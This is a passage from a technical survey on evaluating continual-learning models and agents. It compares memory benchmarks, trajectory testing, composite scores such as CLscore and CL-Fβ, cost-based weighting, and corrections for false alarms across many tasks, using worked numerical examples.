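*AGENTCL* (Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary task sequences with sequences built so that later tasks can reuse partial solutions, evidence or procedures from earlier ones. Ordinary sequences don't guarantee such reuse. The tasks involve programming, research and language reasoning. The ordinary sequences revealed little difference between memory designs, while the purpose-built ones showed more clearly which designs helped agents learn. On ordinary sequences and on separate held-out tasks, memory often brought little benefit and sometimes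 made performance worse.

Purpose-built sequences test whether an agent can use relevant past experience. Ordinary sequences are closer to daily use, where much of what an agent remembers has nothing to do with the current task, and they can reveal when memory harms performance.

Other benchmarks compare performance with and without practice. *EmbodiedCLBench* (2026) has agents attempt each of 100 advanced tasks directly, and then again after completing two related basic tasks. It treats the success rate after practice as a direct reflection of the ability to learn, but this rate also depends on how good the agent was to begin with, so the improvement over the direct attempt is the better measure. *ContinualSkillBench* has 100 connected tasks in each of five fields. Working through the tasks in sequence generally improved results, but the amount varied widely by model and field.

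For agents that do machine learning research, *From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (2026) separately measures how earlier experience affects an agent's starting point, exploration and final result. An agent's notes may give it a better starting solution without improving its final result.

None of these comparisons amounts to retesting old tasks. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) comes closer. Its agents repair code over 12 rounds in which several families of tasks recur, and fixed hidden tests measure how each round affects the current family and the others. These tests serve the same purpose as the columns of an accuracy matrix. In one experiment, the researchers kept the agent's learned skills the same and changed only which tasks the agent could use them for. This change alone determined whether a skill that was useful for its own family improved or harmed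 overall performance.

### Testing the whole course of learning

Tests before release are less informative if a system keeps learning afterwards. Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* that evaluators should study the whole path of a system's behaviour as it gains experience. Each point on this path consists of what the system can do and how it tends to behave. The first point is the system's state at release, which separates its initial ability from later change.

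They propose giving copies of a system long, controlled sequences of experience before release, some typical of ordinary use and some designed to corrupt it. At regular intervals, evaluators switch off learning, so that the system can't learn from the test, and then test its abilities and behaviour. The results would also help train monitors that predict how a system in use is likely to change. The approach covers memory as well as changes to the weights, and safety as well as skill. It is meant to detect failures such as a gradual weakening of safeguards, which ordinary use or deliberate manipulation could cause.

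Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that a general-purpose system that learns separately for each user cannot be retested on every task after each step, as is done in continual learning research. A million users would end up with a million different systems, each with its own history. They also argue that filtering a system's output is not enough, because filters may miss new kinds of behaviour or catch them too late.

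The proposal by Pacchiardi and colleagues may itself run into two difficulties. Small differences in experience could grow until prediction becomes impossible, as happens with long-range weather forecasts. A system might also settle into one of several very different patterns of behaviour, some of which never appear in the trial runs. A single example is enough to prove that either problem exists, but no number of trial runs without one can rule it out. Pacchiardi and colleagues want to start testing current systems to find out how often these problems occur in practice, which is still unknown.

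They also recommend building systems that can pause their learning or return to an earlier state. That would make some mistakes reversible, but only if someone tests the affected abilities and notices the decline.

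## Combining the measures into a single score

A team that has tested several versions of a model often has to choose one that is better at some tasks and worse at others. Suppose a model can already do tasks A, B and C, and its developers want to teach it task D. They try two updates, X and Y, with these accuracies in percent:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 90 | 80 | 70 | 20 |
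| Update X | 88 | 79 | 69 | 60 |
| Update Y | 92 | 84 | 40 | 88 |

X learned D moderately well and lost a point or two on every other task. Y learned D much better and improved on A and B, but lost 30 points on C. Ranking the two requires a rule for trading points on one task against points on another, which a composite score provides.

Building a composite score means choosing the measures, putting them on one scale, giving each a weight, and combining them, usually with some kind of average. Even the plain mean of the four accuracies (65 for the old model, 74 for X and 76 for Y) involves these choices. It uses accuracy as the measure, percentage points as the scale and equal weights, and it lets a gain on one task offset an equal loss on another. Changing any of these choices can change which update ranks first.

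### A change of scale is a change of weight

Equal accuracies can mean different things on different tasks, even though all are percentages. If D has five possible answers, the old model's 20% is no better than guessing. One could rescale D so that guessing counts as 0 and perfect accuracy as 100. X's 60 then becomes 50, Y's 88 becomes 85, and the gap between them grows from 28 points to 35. Giving D a quarter more weight would have the same effect on the comparison. In any weighted sum, stretching a task's scale by some factor has the same effect on comparisons as multiplying its weight by that factor.

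Another common method rescales the scores on each task so that the worst candidate gets 0 and the best gets 1. On task A, the three models range only from 88 to 92, so a difference of four points gives X a 0 and Y a 1. On task D, the range is 68 points, so a point on A counts 17 times as much as a point on D. The mean of the rescaled scores is 0.43 for the old model, 0.39 for X and 0.75 for Y, so X now ranks below the model it beat by nine points on the plain mean.

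These scores also depend on which other models are in the comparison. If a poor version with accuracies of 50, 50, 40 and 60 replaces Y, X gets 0.97 and the old model 0.75, which reverses their order even though neither has changed. Fixed end points, such as chance and perfect accuracy, avoid this problem.

A third option is to divide each change by the old score, as *CFA* (2026) does in a study of forgetting during reinforcement learning. Y's loss on C then becomes 43% instead of 30 points. Because the old model was weak on D, the gains there become 200% for X and 340% for Y, which would dominate an average. *CFA* avoids this by using the ratio only for benchmarks outside the training domain.

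### How much must the new task count?

Suppose that C matters most to the model's users, so the team gives A, B, C and D weights of 0.2, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1. X then scores 73.9, the old model 71.0 and Y 64.0. Y has the highest plain mean, but with these weights it scores lower than the old model.

It is often more useful to ask at what weight the verdict changes. Let w be the weight on D, and let A, B and C share the rest equally. Each score is then (1 − w) times the average on the old tasks plus w times the accuracy on D. The old-task averages are 78.67 for X and 72 for Y, so the two updates are equal when

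78.67(1 − w) + 60w = 72(1 − w) + 88w.

This simplifies to 6.67(1 − w) = 28w, and hence w = 6.67 / 34.67, or about 0.19. The same calculation for X and the old model gives a break-even weight of 0.03:

| Weight on D | Best version |
|---|---|
| Below 3% | Old model |
| 3% to 19% | X |
| Above 19% | Y |

The team only has to agree on one of these ranges, not on an exact weight. Equal weights put D at 25%, not far above the point where the winner changes. They are also less neutral than they look, because they depend on how finely the evaluator divides the old abilities. If the same abilities were split into five tests instead of three, with the same averages for X and Y, D's equal share would be one sixth, or 17%, and X would win.

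The break-even weight applies when A, B and C matter equally. If C's weight is the uncertain one instead, and the other three tasks share the remaining weight equally, X scores higher whenever C's weight is above about 0.30.

### Arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means

The arithmetic mean of n scores is their sum divided by n. The geometric mean is the nth root of their product, and the harmonic mean is n divided by the sum of their reciprocals. All three are the same if the scores are equal. Otherwise, the geometric mean is lower than the arithmetic mean, and the harmonic mean is lower still.

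| How the scores are combined | Old model | X | Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of four tasks | 65.0 | 74.0 | 76.0 |
| Geometric mean of four tasks | 56.3 | 73.2 | 72.2 |
| Harmonic mean of four tasks | 45.5 | 72.5 | 67.6 |
| Arithmetic mean of old-task average and D | 50.0 | 69.3 | 80.0 |
| Harmonic mean of old-task average and D | 32.0 | 68.1 | 79.2 |

Over the four tasks, Y has the higher arithmetic mean, but X has the higher geometric and harmonic means (first three rows). In an arithmetic mean, an extra point counts the same on every task. In a geometric mean, equal percentage changes count the same, so a small gain for Y on C, where it scores 40, raises the mean 2.2 times as much as the same gain on D, where it scores 88. In a harmonic mean, the gain on C raises the mean 2.2², or 4.8, times as much. Y's low score on C therefore hurts it least in the arithmetic mean and most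 in the harmonic mean.

The last row also uses a harmonic mean, but there Y leads by 11 points. This score first takes an ordinary average over the old tasks, which lets A and B partly make up for C. It then applies the harmonic mean, giving D as much weight as the three old tasks together. The term "harmonic mean" therefore doesn't fully describe a score unless the reader also knows what went into it.

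Dividing all the scores on a task by the same number, such as the accuracy of joint training, doesn't change a ranking by geometric mean. But replacing accuracy with error rate can. The geometric mean of the error rates is 23.6% for X and 17.4% for Y, so Y ranks higher because lower is better. The geometric mean of the accuracies depends strongly on Y's poor accuracy on C, while that of the error rates depends strongly on Y's low error rates on the other tasks.

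Geometric and harmonic means are also very sensitive to scores near zero. A single task with no right answers makes the score zero, and an improvement from 1% to 2% on a very hard task raises a geometric mean as much as one from 40% to 80%. This sensitivity also makes the order of averaging matter when training is repeated. Suppose Y's 40% on C were the average of one run with 80% and another with 0%, with the other scores unchanged. The geometric mean of the averages would still be 72.2, but the average of the two runs' geometric means would be only 42.9. It is therefore better to calculate the score for each run and then average the results. Liu and colleagues, whose method revises a language model's written instructions, follow this order for stability and plasticity.

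Instead of choosing a mean, one can vary how many of the worst results to include. The worst-k curve in *CFA* averages the k benchmarks with the largest relative losses, for every k from one up to the whole set. For Y, the average change on the old tasks is −43% for the worst task, −20% for the worst two and −12% for all three. For X, it stays around −2% throughout. Applied to the plain accuracies on all four tasks, the same idea gives:

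| Tasks averaged | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| Worst one | 60.0 | 40.0 |
| Worst two | 64.5 | 62.0 |
| Worst three | 69.3 | 70.7 |
| All four | 74.0 | 76.0 |

The lead switches between X and Y when going from two tasks to three. A curve like this is more informative than any single point on it, but choosing between X and Y still requires choosing a k.

### Seven measures in one score

Memory and computation matter in an update as well as accuracy, since some methods store old data, enlarge the network or need far more computation. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues therefore combined seven measures into a CLscore. They borrowed the procedure from multi-attribute value theory, a method for choosing between options, such as houses, when objectives such as price, size and distance from work conflict. It gives each option a value between 0 and 1 on each objective, multiplies the values by weights that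 add up to 1, and sums the results.

In the formulas below, N is the number of tasks, BWT is the mean of all changes in accuracy on old tasks since the network learned them, and Mem is the memory used.

| Measure | Formula |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | Mean of R(i,j) on and below the diagonal of the accuracy matrix |
| Remembering | 1 + min(BWT, 0) |
| Positive backward transfer | max(BWT, 0) |
| Forward transfer | Mean of R(i,j) above the diagonal |
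| Model size | min[1, mean of Mem(first model) / Mem(model i)] |
| Sample storage | 1 − min[1, mean of Mem(samples stored at stage i) / Mem(all training data)] |
| Computing | min[1, mean of ε × Ops(one pass over task i) / Ops(learning task i)] |

Ops counts multiplications and additions. One pass runs the task's data through the network once and calculates the weight changes. The factor ε keeps the computing values from all being close to zero. Higher is better for every measure. For the three-task matrix used earlier in the report, accuracy is 500/6 = 83.3%, and BWT is −10 points, so remembering is 0.90.

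Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues calculated the score for the five methods they tested on ten CIFAR-100 tasks, averaging three runs. Full retraining starts from scratch for each new task, using all the data so far. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) uses distillation to preserve the old network's outputs, while Synaptic Intelligence (SI), like EWC, limits how much important weights can change. The table leaves out forward transfer, which was the same for every method, and positive backward transfer, which was 0.07 for full retraining and zero for the rest.

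| Method | Accuracy | Remembering | Model size | Storage | Computing | CLscore, equal weights | CLscore, 40% on accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 0.38 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.45 | 0.5140 | 0.5529 |
| Full retraining | 0.72 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.5128 | 0.6223 |
| EWC | 0.59 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.35 | 0.4894 | 0.6449 |
| LwF | 0.53 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.5768 | 0.6554 |
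| SI | 0.58 | 0.96 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.36 | 0.4861 | 0.6372 |

The last column gives 40% of the weight to accuracy, 20% to storage, 15% to remembering, 10% to computing and 5% to each of the other three. (These are the weights printed with the paper's results. Its text lists different ones, which do not reproduce the scores.)

With equal weights, plain training narrowly beats full retraining, although it is only about half as accurate. Full retraining is ahead by 0.34 on accuracy, 0.33 on remembering and 0.07 on positive backward transfer, a total of 0.74. It is behind by 0.45 on storage and 0.30 on computing, a total of 0.75. The final scores differ by only 0.0012, which is small enough to be noise. When accuracy gets 40% of the weight, full retraining's weighted advantages add up to 0.19 and its disadvantages to 0.12, so it moves ahead of plain training, but it still ranks fourth of five.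 LwF comes first with both sets of weights, and with another set that doubles the weight on computing and reduces the weight on remembering, even though it has the second-lowest accuracy.

Plain training and full retraining score almost the same when all seven measures have equal weight. If the weight is split equally within the three resource measures and within the four performance measures, full retraining scores higher as long as the resource measures get less than 42.6% of the total. Equal weights give them 3/7, or 42.9%, so adding or dropping a single measure could have changed which method scored higher.

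The scales of the resource measures are also hard to defend. The storage measure depends on the stored samples as a fraction of all the training data. Full retraining stores nothing before the first task and nine tenths of the data before the last, or 45% on average, which gives it a storage score of 0.55. It would get the same score for a data set a million times larger. All the training images in CIFAR-100 take up about 150 megabytes, which costs almost nothing to store, yet full retraining loses more on the storage term than it gains from its higher accuracy. The computing measure depends on the choice of ε. Halving ε would halve every computing value, and full retraining would then beat plain training by 0.02 with equal weights.

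When the measures are weighted equally, EWC and SI rank below plain training, mainly because of model size. Their model-size score of 0.40 is what the formula gives if memory use triples after the first task and then stays constant, presumably because they keep a copy of the old weights and an importance value for each. If model size did not count against it, EWC would score 0.575, almost the same as LwF.

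The formulas give a stranger result for a network that never trains and simply guesses. Its accuracy and forward transfer would be 0.1. It would forget nothing, store nothing and never grow, so its scores for remembering, storage and model size would all be 1. Its computing score would also be 1 if zero computation counts as perfectly efficient. With equal weights, its CLscore would then be 4.2/7 = 0.60, higher than that of any of the five real methods.

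A weighted sum of the measures makes sense only if the value of improving one measure does not depend on the others. That assumption fails here, because low storage is worth nothing in a network that is no more accurate than guessing. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues treat the score as optional, and consider it most meaningful where a research community has agreed on the criteria or the application clearly determines the weights.

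### A harmonic mean of learning and retention

A harmonic mean prevents a model from making up for a total failure to learn by forgetting nothing. Joshi, Chowdhury and Uysal (2025), in *SWE-Bench-CL*, propose such a score for programming agents. Their benchmark arranges 273 real software problems from eight Python projects into sequences, so that an agent can learn about a project as it goes along. They define plasticity P as learning accuracy and stability S as 1 minus the average forgetting. The score is

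CL-Fβ = (1 + β²) × P × S / (β² × P + S).

With β = 1, this is the ordinary harmonic mean of P and S. The formula comes from information retrieval, where it combines precision (the share of retrieved documents that are relevant) with recall (the share of relevant documents that are retrieved). Taking reciprocals shows what β does:

1 / CL-Fβ = [1 / (1 + β²)] × (1 / P) + [β² / (1 + β²)] × (1 / S).

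The weight on stability is β² / (1 + β²), which is 50% for β = 1 and 80% for β = 2.

For updates X and Y, P can be the accuracy on the new task D, and S can be 1 minus the mean drop in accuracy on the old tasks. X has a P of 0.60 and a mean drop of 1.3 percentage points, so its S is 0.987. Y has a P of 0.88 and a mean drop of 8 percentage points, so its S is 0.92.

| β | Weight on stability | X | Y |
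|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.651 | 0.888 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.746 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 80% | 0.874 | 0.912 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.927 | 0.916 |

X scores higher only when β exceeds about 2.7, which gives stability more than 88% of the weight. Choosing β = 2 to protect old skills would therefore still select the update that lost 30 points on one of them. The loss on C has little effect on this score because the gains on A and B offset part of it, and because stability reaches zero only with a mean drop of 100 points. By comparison, the weighted mean in the earlier calculation favoured X once the old tasks together had more than 81% of the weight.

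The score solves the problem of the untrained network. A model with P = 0.05 and perfect stability gets 0.10, whereas the arithmetic mean of the two would be 0.53. But stability as Joshi and colleagues define it still depends on how much the model learned. Consider a long sequence of tasks and these four models:

| Success just after learning | Kept on old tasks | S | CL-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | Everything | 1.00 | 0.46 |
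| 30% | Nothing | 0.70 | 0.42 |
| 90% | Everything | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 90% | Nothing | 0.10 | 0.18 |

The weak learner that forgets everything gets more than twice the score of the strong learner that forgets everything, although both fail on all the old tasks and the strong one does better on its latest task. Dividing each drop by the initial success rate, as Huihan Liu and colleagues did for robots, would make S and the combined score zero for both.

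CL-F1 barely reflects forgetting when success rates are low, as they can be on difficult benchmarks. Joshi and colleagues tested several language models on their tasks, and the pass rates were generally below 8.5%, largely because the standard testing software did not fit the new benchmark. They consider these results unreliable and give no values for the combined score. If an agent's success rate were 8.5% just after learning, its CL-F1 would be about 0.16 whether it later forgot everything or nothing.

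### Counting the same loss twice

Joshi and colleagues also propose a broader composite:

CL-Score = ACC − λ_F × F + λ_FT × FT + λ_BWT × BWT + λ_AULC × AULC + CL-Fβ.

ACC is average accuracy, F is forgetting, FT is forward transfer, BWT is backward transfer, and AULC is the area under the learning curve. The λs are adjustable weights. For example, Joshi and colleagues suggest penalizing forgetting more for safety-critical code and rewarding forward transfer more for rapid prototyping.

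This score counts forgetting several times. Forgetting lowers average accuracy, as the identity linking average accuracy to backward transfer shows, and it also enters through F, BWT and CL-Fβ. F and BWT are nearly always the same number with opposite signs, because this version of F uses the best accuracy reached up to the point when the model learned the task. The weights λ_F and λ_BWT therefore adjust the same thing.

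The three-task matrix shows the size of the effect. Forgetting lowered its average accuracy from 87.3% to 76.0%. With β = 1, λ_AULC = 0 and the other λs set to 1, the same forgetting lowers the CL-Score by 0.53:

| Part of the score | Reduction due to forgetting |
|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 0.113 |
| Forgetting | 0.170 |
| Backward transfer | 0.170 |
| CL-F1 | 0.081 |
| Total | 0.535 |

A second network that forgot nothing, but learned the tasks only to an average of 76.0%, would score 0.18 below the same ideal. Both networks finish with the same average accuracy, but the penalty is about three times as large for the one that forgot. CLscore has a milder form of this problem, since forgetting lowers both accuracy and remembering.

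Subtracting a forgetting term from average accuracy gives the old tasks more weight. If the score is the plain mean minus λ times the mean drop on the old tasks, then with λ = 1, X gets 74 − 1.3 = 72.7 and Y gets 76 − 8 = 68. Each old task has a weight of 1/4 + 1/3 and D has 1/4, so D's share of the total weight falls from 25% to 12.5%. The two updates score the same at λ = 0.3, where D's share is 19%, the break-even weight found earlier.

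An extra penalty for forgetting is sometimes justified, because people may build their work around a network's skill, and losing it can then do more harm than if the network had never had it. In that case, explicitly giving old tasks more weight, or stating how much extra harm results when the network fails at something it used to do, is clearer than adding overlapping measures whose combined effect is hard to see.

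### Cost as a common unit

Weights are not arbitrary if each error has a known cost. Suppose tasks A to D are four kinds of request to a company's model, with these monthly numbers:

| Task | Requests | Cost per error | Cost if every answer were wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2,000 | $1 | $2,000 |
| B | 1,000 | $2 | $2,000 |
| C | 500 | $10 | $5,000 |
| D | 1,000 | $1 | $1,000 |

The values in the last column are in the ratio 0.2 to 0.2 to 0.5 to 0.1, the same weights that rank X first. C is the rarest request but gets half the weight because its errors are so expensive. At the measured accuracies, errors cost $2,900 a month with the old model, $2,610 with X and $3,600 with Y.

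Measuring costs in dollars also lets the score include the cost of the update itself, without the artificial scales of CLscore. X saves $290 a month. If preparing and testing it costs $5,000, it pays for itself after about 17 months, which is too long if the company replaces its model every year. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) credits Žliobaitė and colleagues (2015) with treating the decision to update as an investment that has to earn a return. The 2026 paper also considers alerting someone or going back to an earlier version instead of retraining, each with its own cost.

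Such calculations are a natural fit for factories, where retraining on everything is often impossible because old data may be too bulky to keep or company rules may forbid keeping it. In *Slowing Down Forgetting in Continual Learning*, Janetzky, Schlagenhauf and colleagues (2026) introduced ReCL, a method that reconstructs old training examples from the network itself. Training tends to settle on weights that keep examples as far as possible from the boundary between classes, and ReCL uses this tendency to work back from the weights to the data. The network then trains on both the reconstructed examples and the new ones. Janetzky and colleagues tested ReCL on public data sets and on predictive maintenance at the engineering company Bosch, using data from a high-volume precision-machining process, and they report large performance gains.

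How much money such gains save depends on which errors disappear. A missed fault can stop a production line, while a false alarm may cost only an unnecessary inspection. *Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* (2026) gives a simple formula for this. It divides a machine's sensor record into time windows and measures cost in units of one missed faulty window. If a false alarm costs κ of these units, a detector with precision P and recall R has an expected cost per faulty window of

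C(κ) = κ × R × (1 − P) / P + (1 − R).

The last term is the share of faulty windows that the detector misses. The rest is the penalty for false alarms, because a detector with precision P raises R(1 − P)/P false alarms for every R true ones.

The study compares different detectors, but the formula can also compare a detector before and after an update. Suppose an update raises recall from 0.70 to 0.90 but lowers precision from 0.80 to 0.60. The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, falls from 0.75 to 0.72. The expected cost is 0.175κ + 0.30 for the old detector and 0.60κ + 0.10 for the new one, so the update lowers the expected cost if a false alarm costs less than 0.47 times as much as a missed window. At κ = 0.1, the expected cost falls from 0.32 to 0.16. *Cost-Sensitive Learning for Predictive Maintenance* (Spiegel, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) makes the general point that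 the model with the highest F1 score does not necessarily have the lowest maintenance cost.

*Cross-Asset Knowledge Transfer for Early Fault Detection of Data-Scarce Assets* reports that a detector called ADANN was cheaper than one competitor when κ was above 0.52 and cheaper than another when κ was above 0.34. The paper calls the cost model illustrative. Real costs depend on when the first alarm comes, whether repeated alarms during the same fault cost extra, and the particular machine. The break-even values of κ also use average results and ignore variation between training runs.

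Double counting can also occur when adding up costs. *Agent Calibration under Deployment Change* (2026) compares two ways of keeping an agent working as conditions change: maintaining only the software around the model, or also training the agent's behaviour. The total cost of either option over T periods is its setup cost plus, for each period, the cost of labour, training computation, fixed operation, serving requests, and any failures not counted elsewhere. The categories must not overlap, so if labour already includes the hours spent fixing the agent's mistakes, those hours must not be counted again as a cost of failure. The paper also compares costs only between options that meet the same requirements, since an agent that does less may be cheaper for that reason alone.

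Many costs are hard to estimate. *Retraining as Approximate Bayesian Inference* (2026), which treats the decision to retrain as a comparison of costs, acknowledges that some organisations cannot put a figure on the harm from an outdated model because the effects are widely spread or disputed. The paper suggests working out what would have to be true for each policy to be right, so that people can argue about those assumptions directly. The company can easily count its requests, but it is likely to be less sure of the $10 for an error on C. With the other figures fixed, Y is cheaper than X only if an error on C costs less than about $3.17, so a manager who is sure it costs at least $5 can rule out Y without knowing the exact amount.

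## One score or a report for each task

Once a team has fixed the weights of a composite score, the score determines which of two networks ranks higher. This doesn't settle whether the team should base its choice on that score or on separate results for each task.

### The case for one score, and the objections

A team must eventually decide from the results for all the tasks whether to release an update or keep the old model. Someone who looks at X's four accuracies and approves the release has judged that 40 points on D outweigh the 4 points lost across A, B and C. A composite score makes that judgement explicit. The team could instead avoid trading one task against another by requiring the update to pass a separate test on every task, just as a candidate who runs a red light fails a driving test however well they park. This suits cases where people who rely on one task get nothing from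 a gain on another.

The case for a single number seems even stronger in automated search, because the software has to pick one of hundreds of settings without human judgment. De Lange and colleagues kept the settings with the highest average accuracy. Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues did the same with their own version of average accuracy, although they then scored the methods on seven measures. A search can also improve one quantity while keeping others within limits. GEM, the method of Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, treats the loss on each old task as such a limit.

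Researchers can also use limits to choose settings. The procedure in *A continual learning survey* (2019) uses only data from the new task. It trains a copy of the model without protection against forgetting to find the best accuracy it can reach on that task. It then applies strong protection and weakens it step by step until accuracy on the new task is within a set margin of that best value. *Lifelong Learning with Task-Specific Adaptation* (2025) sets the limit at 95% of the unprotected accuracy. *Relative Parameter Importance in Task-Agnostic Replay-Free Continual Learning* (2026) starts with protection so strong that accuracy on the new task is zero.

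The stated purpose of CLscore was ranking. But a ranking can be less exact than a list of scores suggests. The model-ranking site Arena publishes each model's rank together with the best and worst rank that the uncertainty in the scores allows. Rankings also create odd incentives. In *Utility is in the Eye of the User*, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2020) imagine a task on which a simple model reaches 78%, a better one 81% and a very large one 92%. A small, cheap model with 85% would be valuable to many users, but a leaderboard gives little reason to build it.

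The best argument for a single score is that anyone can inspect its weights. A reader who judges a model from 20 rows of results also weights them, but nobody can check how, and the weighting may shift to fit a conclusion the reader already favours. Ethayarajh and Jurafsky object that users value different things, so no ranking can satisfy them all. They propose publishing the separate measures and letting each user set the weights and filter out unsuitable models. For a group with a common purpose, one could estimate the weights by asking, for example, how much its members would pay to halve a model's response time.

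A reader who disagrees with the published weights needs the results for each task to recalculate the score, so the argument from openness also supports publishing the table of results. For the composite indicators that governments use, Saisana and Tarantola (2002) similarly recommend reading each indicator together with its components and making the judgements behind it transparent.

A mean can also hide who is harmed. If tasks A, B, C and D have different users, update Y doubles the errors that C's users see, from 30 to 60 in every 100 requests, while mean accuracy over the four tasks rises by 11 points. Reporting accuracy for each task shows this loss but can miss others. If a tenth of each task's users write in a dialect and accuracy for them falls by 20 points, accuracy on each task falls by only 2 points. Finding this loss requires separate results for groups of users, and Ethayarajh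 and Jurafsky suggest reporting performance for the worst-off group.

### False alarms in a table of twenty tasks

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato used sequences of 20 tasks, so each of their accuracy matrices has 400 entries. Judging the latest update takes only the bottom two rows, but that still leaves 20 changes to interpret, and some will look alarming by chance. For a task with 100 questions and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 100), or 4 points. In a paired test with a flip rate of 9%, the standard error of the change is 3 points. If an update leaves true accuracy unchanged on 20 such tasks, the largest apparent gain will still be between 5 and 6 points on average, as will the largest apparent loss.

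An author can then emphasize the row that supports the argument without stating anything false. Naming the most important tasks before the test prevents this. The weights in a single score should also be set before the test, because an author who already knows the results can choose a weight of 15% for D to make X win or 25% to make Y win.

Testing each change for significance does not by itself prevent false alarms. With 20 independent tests at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%.

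The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so each of 20 p-values has to be below 0.0025. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19, and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. Both keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%, even if the tests are not independent. The Benjamini-Hochberg method allows some false alarms but limits their expected share among the reported losses to 5%, if the tests are independent. It finds the largest i for which the i-th smallest p-value is at most 0.05 × i/20, and reports the losses with the i smallest p-values.

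Suppose the four smallest of 20 p-values are 0.001, 0.0026, 0.006 and 0.012, and the rest are above 0.05:

| Method | Losses reported |
|---|---|
| No correction | 4 |
| Benjamini-Hochberg | 3 |
| Holm | 2 |
| Bonferroni | 1 |

A stricter significance threshold reduces false alarms but misses more real losses. At a threshold of 0.0025 instead of 0.05, a test needs about 2.2 times as many questions to keep an 80% chance of detecting the same loss. A team could hide a harmful update by adding tasks until no single loss is significant. Reporting the range of losses consistent with the data is therefore better than reporting only that none was significant.

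Retesting apparent losses with fresh questions also limits false alarms. If a team tests 20 tasks at the 5% level and nothing has changed, about one task will show a significant loss and need retesting. The chance that any task shows a significant loss in both tests is 1 − (1 − 0.05²)²⁰, or about 5%. Because so few tasks need retesting, the team can make the second test large enough to detect most real losses.

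A single score chosen in advance needs only one statistical test, and it pools the questions from all tasks. With 20 tasks of 100 questions each, and a standard error of 3 points for the change on each task, the standard error of the mean change is 3/√20 = 0.67 points. A loss of 2 points on every task would be three standard errors in the mean but could easily go unnoticed in each task's result. A loss of 30 points on one task would stand out in that task's result, but gains of 1.6 points on each of the others would cancel it in the mean. Publishing both the single score and the results for each task is useful because they detect different kinds of damage.

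*Metritocracy* (2025) uses voting theory to choose a small set of measures that represents the full set, which can shorten the table. But a measure chosen because it agrees with many others may poorly reflect a drop in performance on only one task, so the full table should remain available.

### Rules between a score and a table

Several rules use more information than a plain mean but still help with the decision. They disagree about X and Y:

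| Rule | Version selected |
|---|---|
| Highest average accuracy | Y |
| Highest average accuracy, with backward transfer deciding between averages within 3 points | X |
| Highest accuracy on D, with no old task losing more than 5 points | X |
| The same, with a limit of 1 point | Old model |
| Smallest mean loss on old tasks, with accuracy on D at least 95% of unprotected training | Y |
| Highest accuracy on the worst task | X |
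| Smallest loss on the worst-hit old task | Old model |
| Keep every version that no other beats | All three |

(The fifth rule assumes that unprotected training would reach 90% on D, so the limit is 85.5%.)

For models with similar average accuracy, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's rule of thumb is to prefer the one with higher backward and forward transfer. X and Y have the same forward transfer because they start from the same model, but X has lost much less accuracy on the old tasks, so the rule favors X if their averages count as similar. The rule does not define "similar". If it means within one point, Y ranks higher because its average accuracy is more than one point above X's.

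A fixed tolerance can also produce circular rankings. Suppose an update Z scores 91, 83, 39 and 99, an average of 78. With a tolerance of 3 points, X beats Y and Y beats Z on transfer, but Z beats X on average accuracy. One way to avoid this is to find the highest average first and compare transfer only among versions within 3 points of it. Y then wins, but X would win if Z were left out.

A limit on the loss for any old task prevents gains elsewhere from hiding a serious loss. Its main weakness is that noise can trigger it. Suppose there are 19 old tasks with 100 questions each and a flip rate of 9%. A rule that rejects any update with a measured loss of more than 5 points on any task would reject about half of all harmless updates. With 1,000 questions per task, it would reject almost none. The limit should also apply to the total loss since a fixed earlier version, to catch a slow decline.

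Judging models by their worst task can mean comparing either their lowest accuracy on any task or their largest drop in accuracy. X wins on lowest accuracy, with 60% compared with 40% for Y and 20% for the old model. But this comparison ignores all the other tasks, so an update with 60% on all four would tie with X. The old model can never lose on largest drop, because its accuracy doesn't change.

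A version belongs to the undominated set if no other version is at least as good on every measure and better on at least one. On a plot of average accuracy on the old tasks against accuracy on D, the old model is at (80, 20), X at (78.7, 60) and Y at (72, 88). All three are undominated because whichever of any two is better on one axis is worse on the other. The plot helps discard clearly inferior updates, but averaging the old tasks can hide a valuable one. An update with accuracies of 80, 70, 75 and 58 on tasks A to D would be worse than X on both axes, although it is the best of all on C. Using a separate axis for each task avoids this, but then almost nothing is discarded. If separate coin flips decided which of two updates was better on each of 20 tasks, one would beat the other on all 20 only about twice in a million comparisons.

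In their survey of continual learning for language models, Chen and colleagues plot average performance against forgetting for seven training methods, tested on two benchmarks with two task orders each. On the overall averages, three methods are not beaten on both measures by any other: LFPT5 (50.7 for performance and 14.8 for forgetting), TaSL (50.0 and 12.2) and O-LoRA (47.9 and 9.1). Yet in three of the four separate tests, another method beats LFPT5 on both measures. LFPT5 is among the three overall because it did so well in the remaining test, where it was best on both. Forgetting is also a poor axis because a model that never learns has nothing to forget, so no other model can beat it on both measures. Accuracy on old tasks and accuracy on new tasks are better axes.

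### A stability budget in practice

Kang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Harness Continual Learning*, use a limit on losses to control how an agent changes. They keep the language model's weights fixed and update its harness, the surrounding prompts, memories, skills and rules for choosing among them. The model proposes changes to the harness after seeing how its work turned out. A new version replaces the current one only if it meets three conditions:

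- it improves performance on the current task by at least a set amount;
- it fails at most b of the saved test cases from earlier tasks that the current version solves;
- its outputs and use of tools remain valid.

If several versions qualify, the one that performs best on the current task is selected. If versions tie, the one with the fewest losses on the saved cases is selected. The budget b limits the number of negative flips, so newly solved cases do not offset losses.

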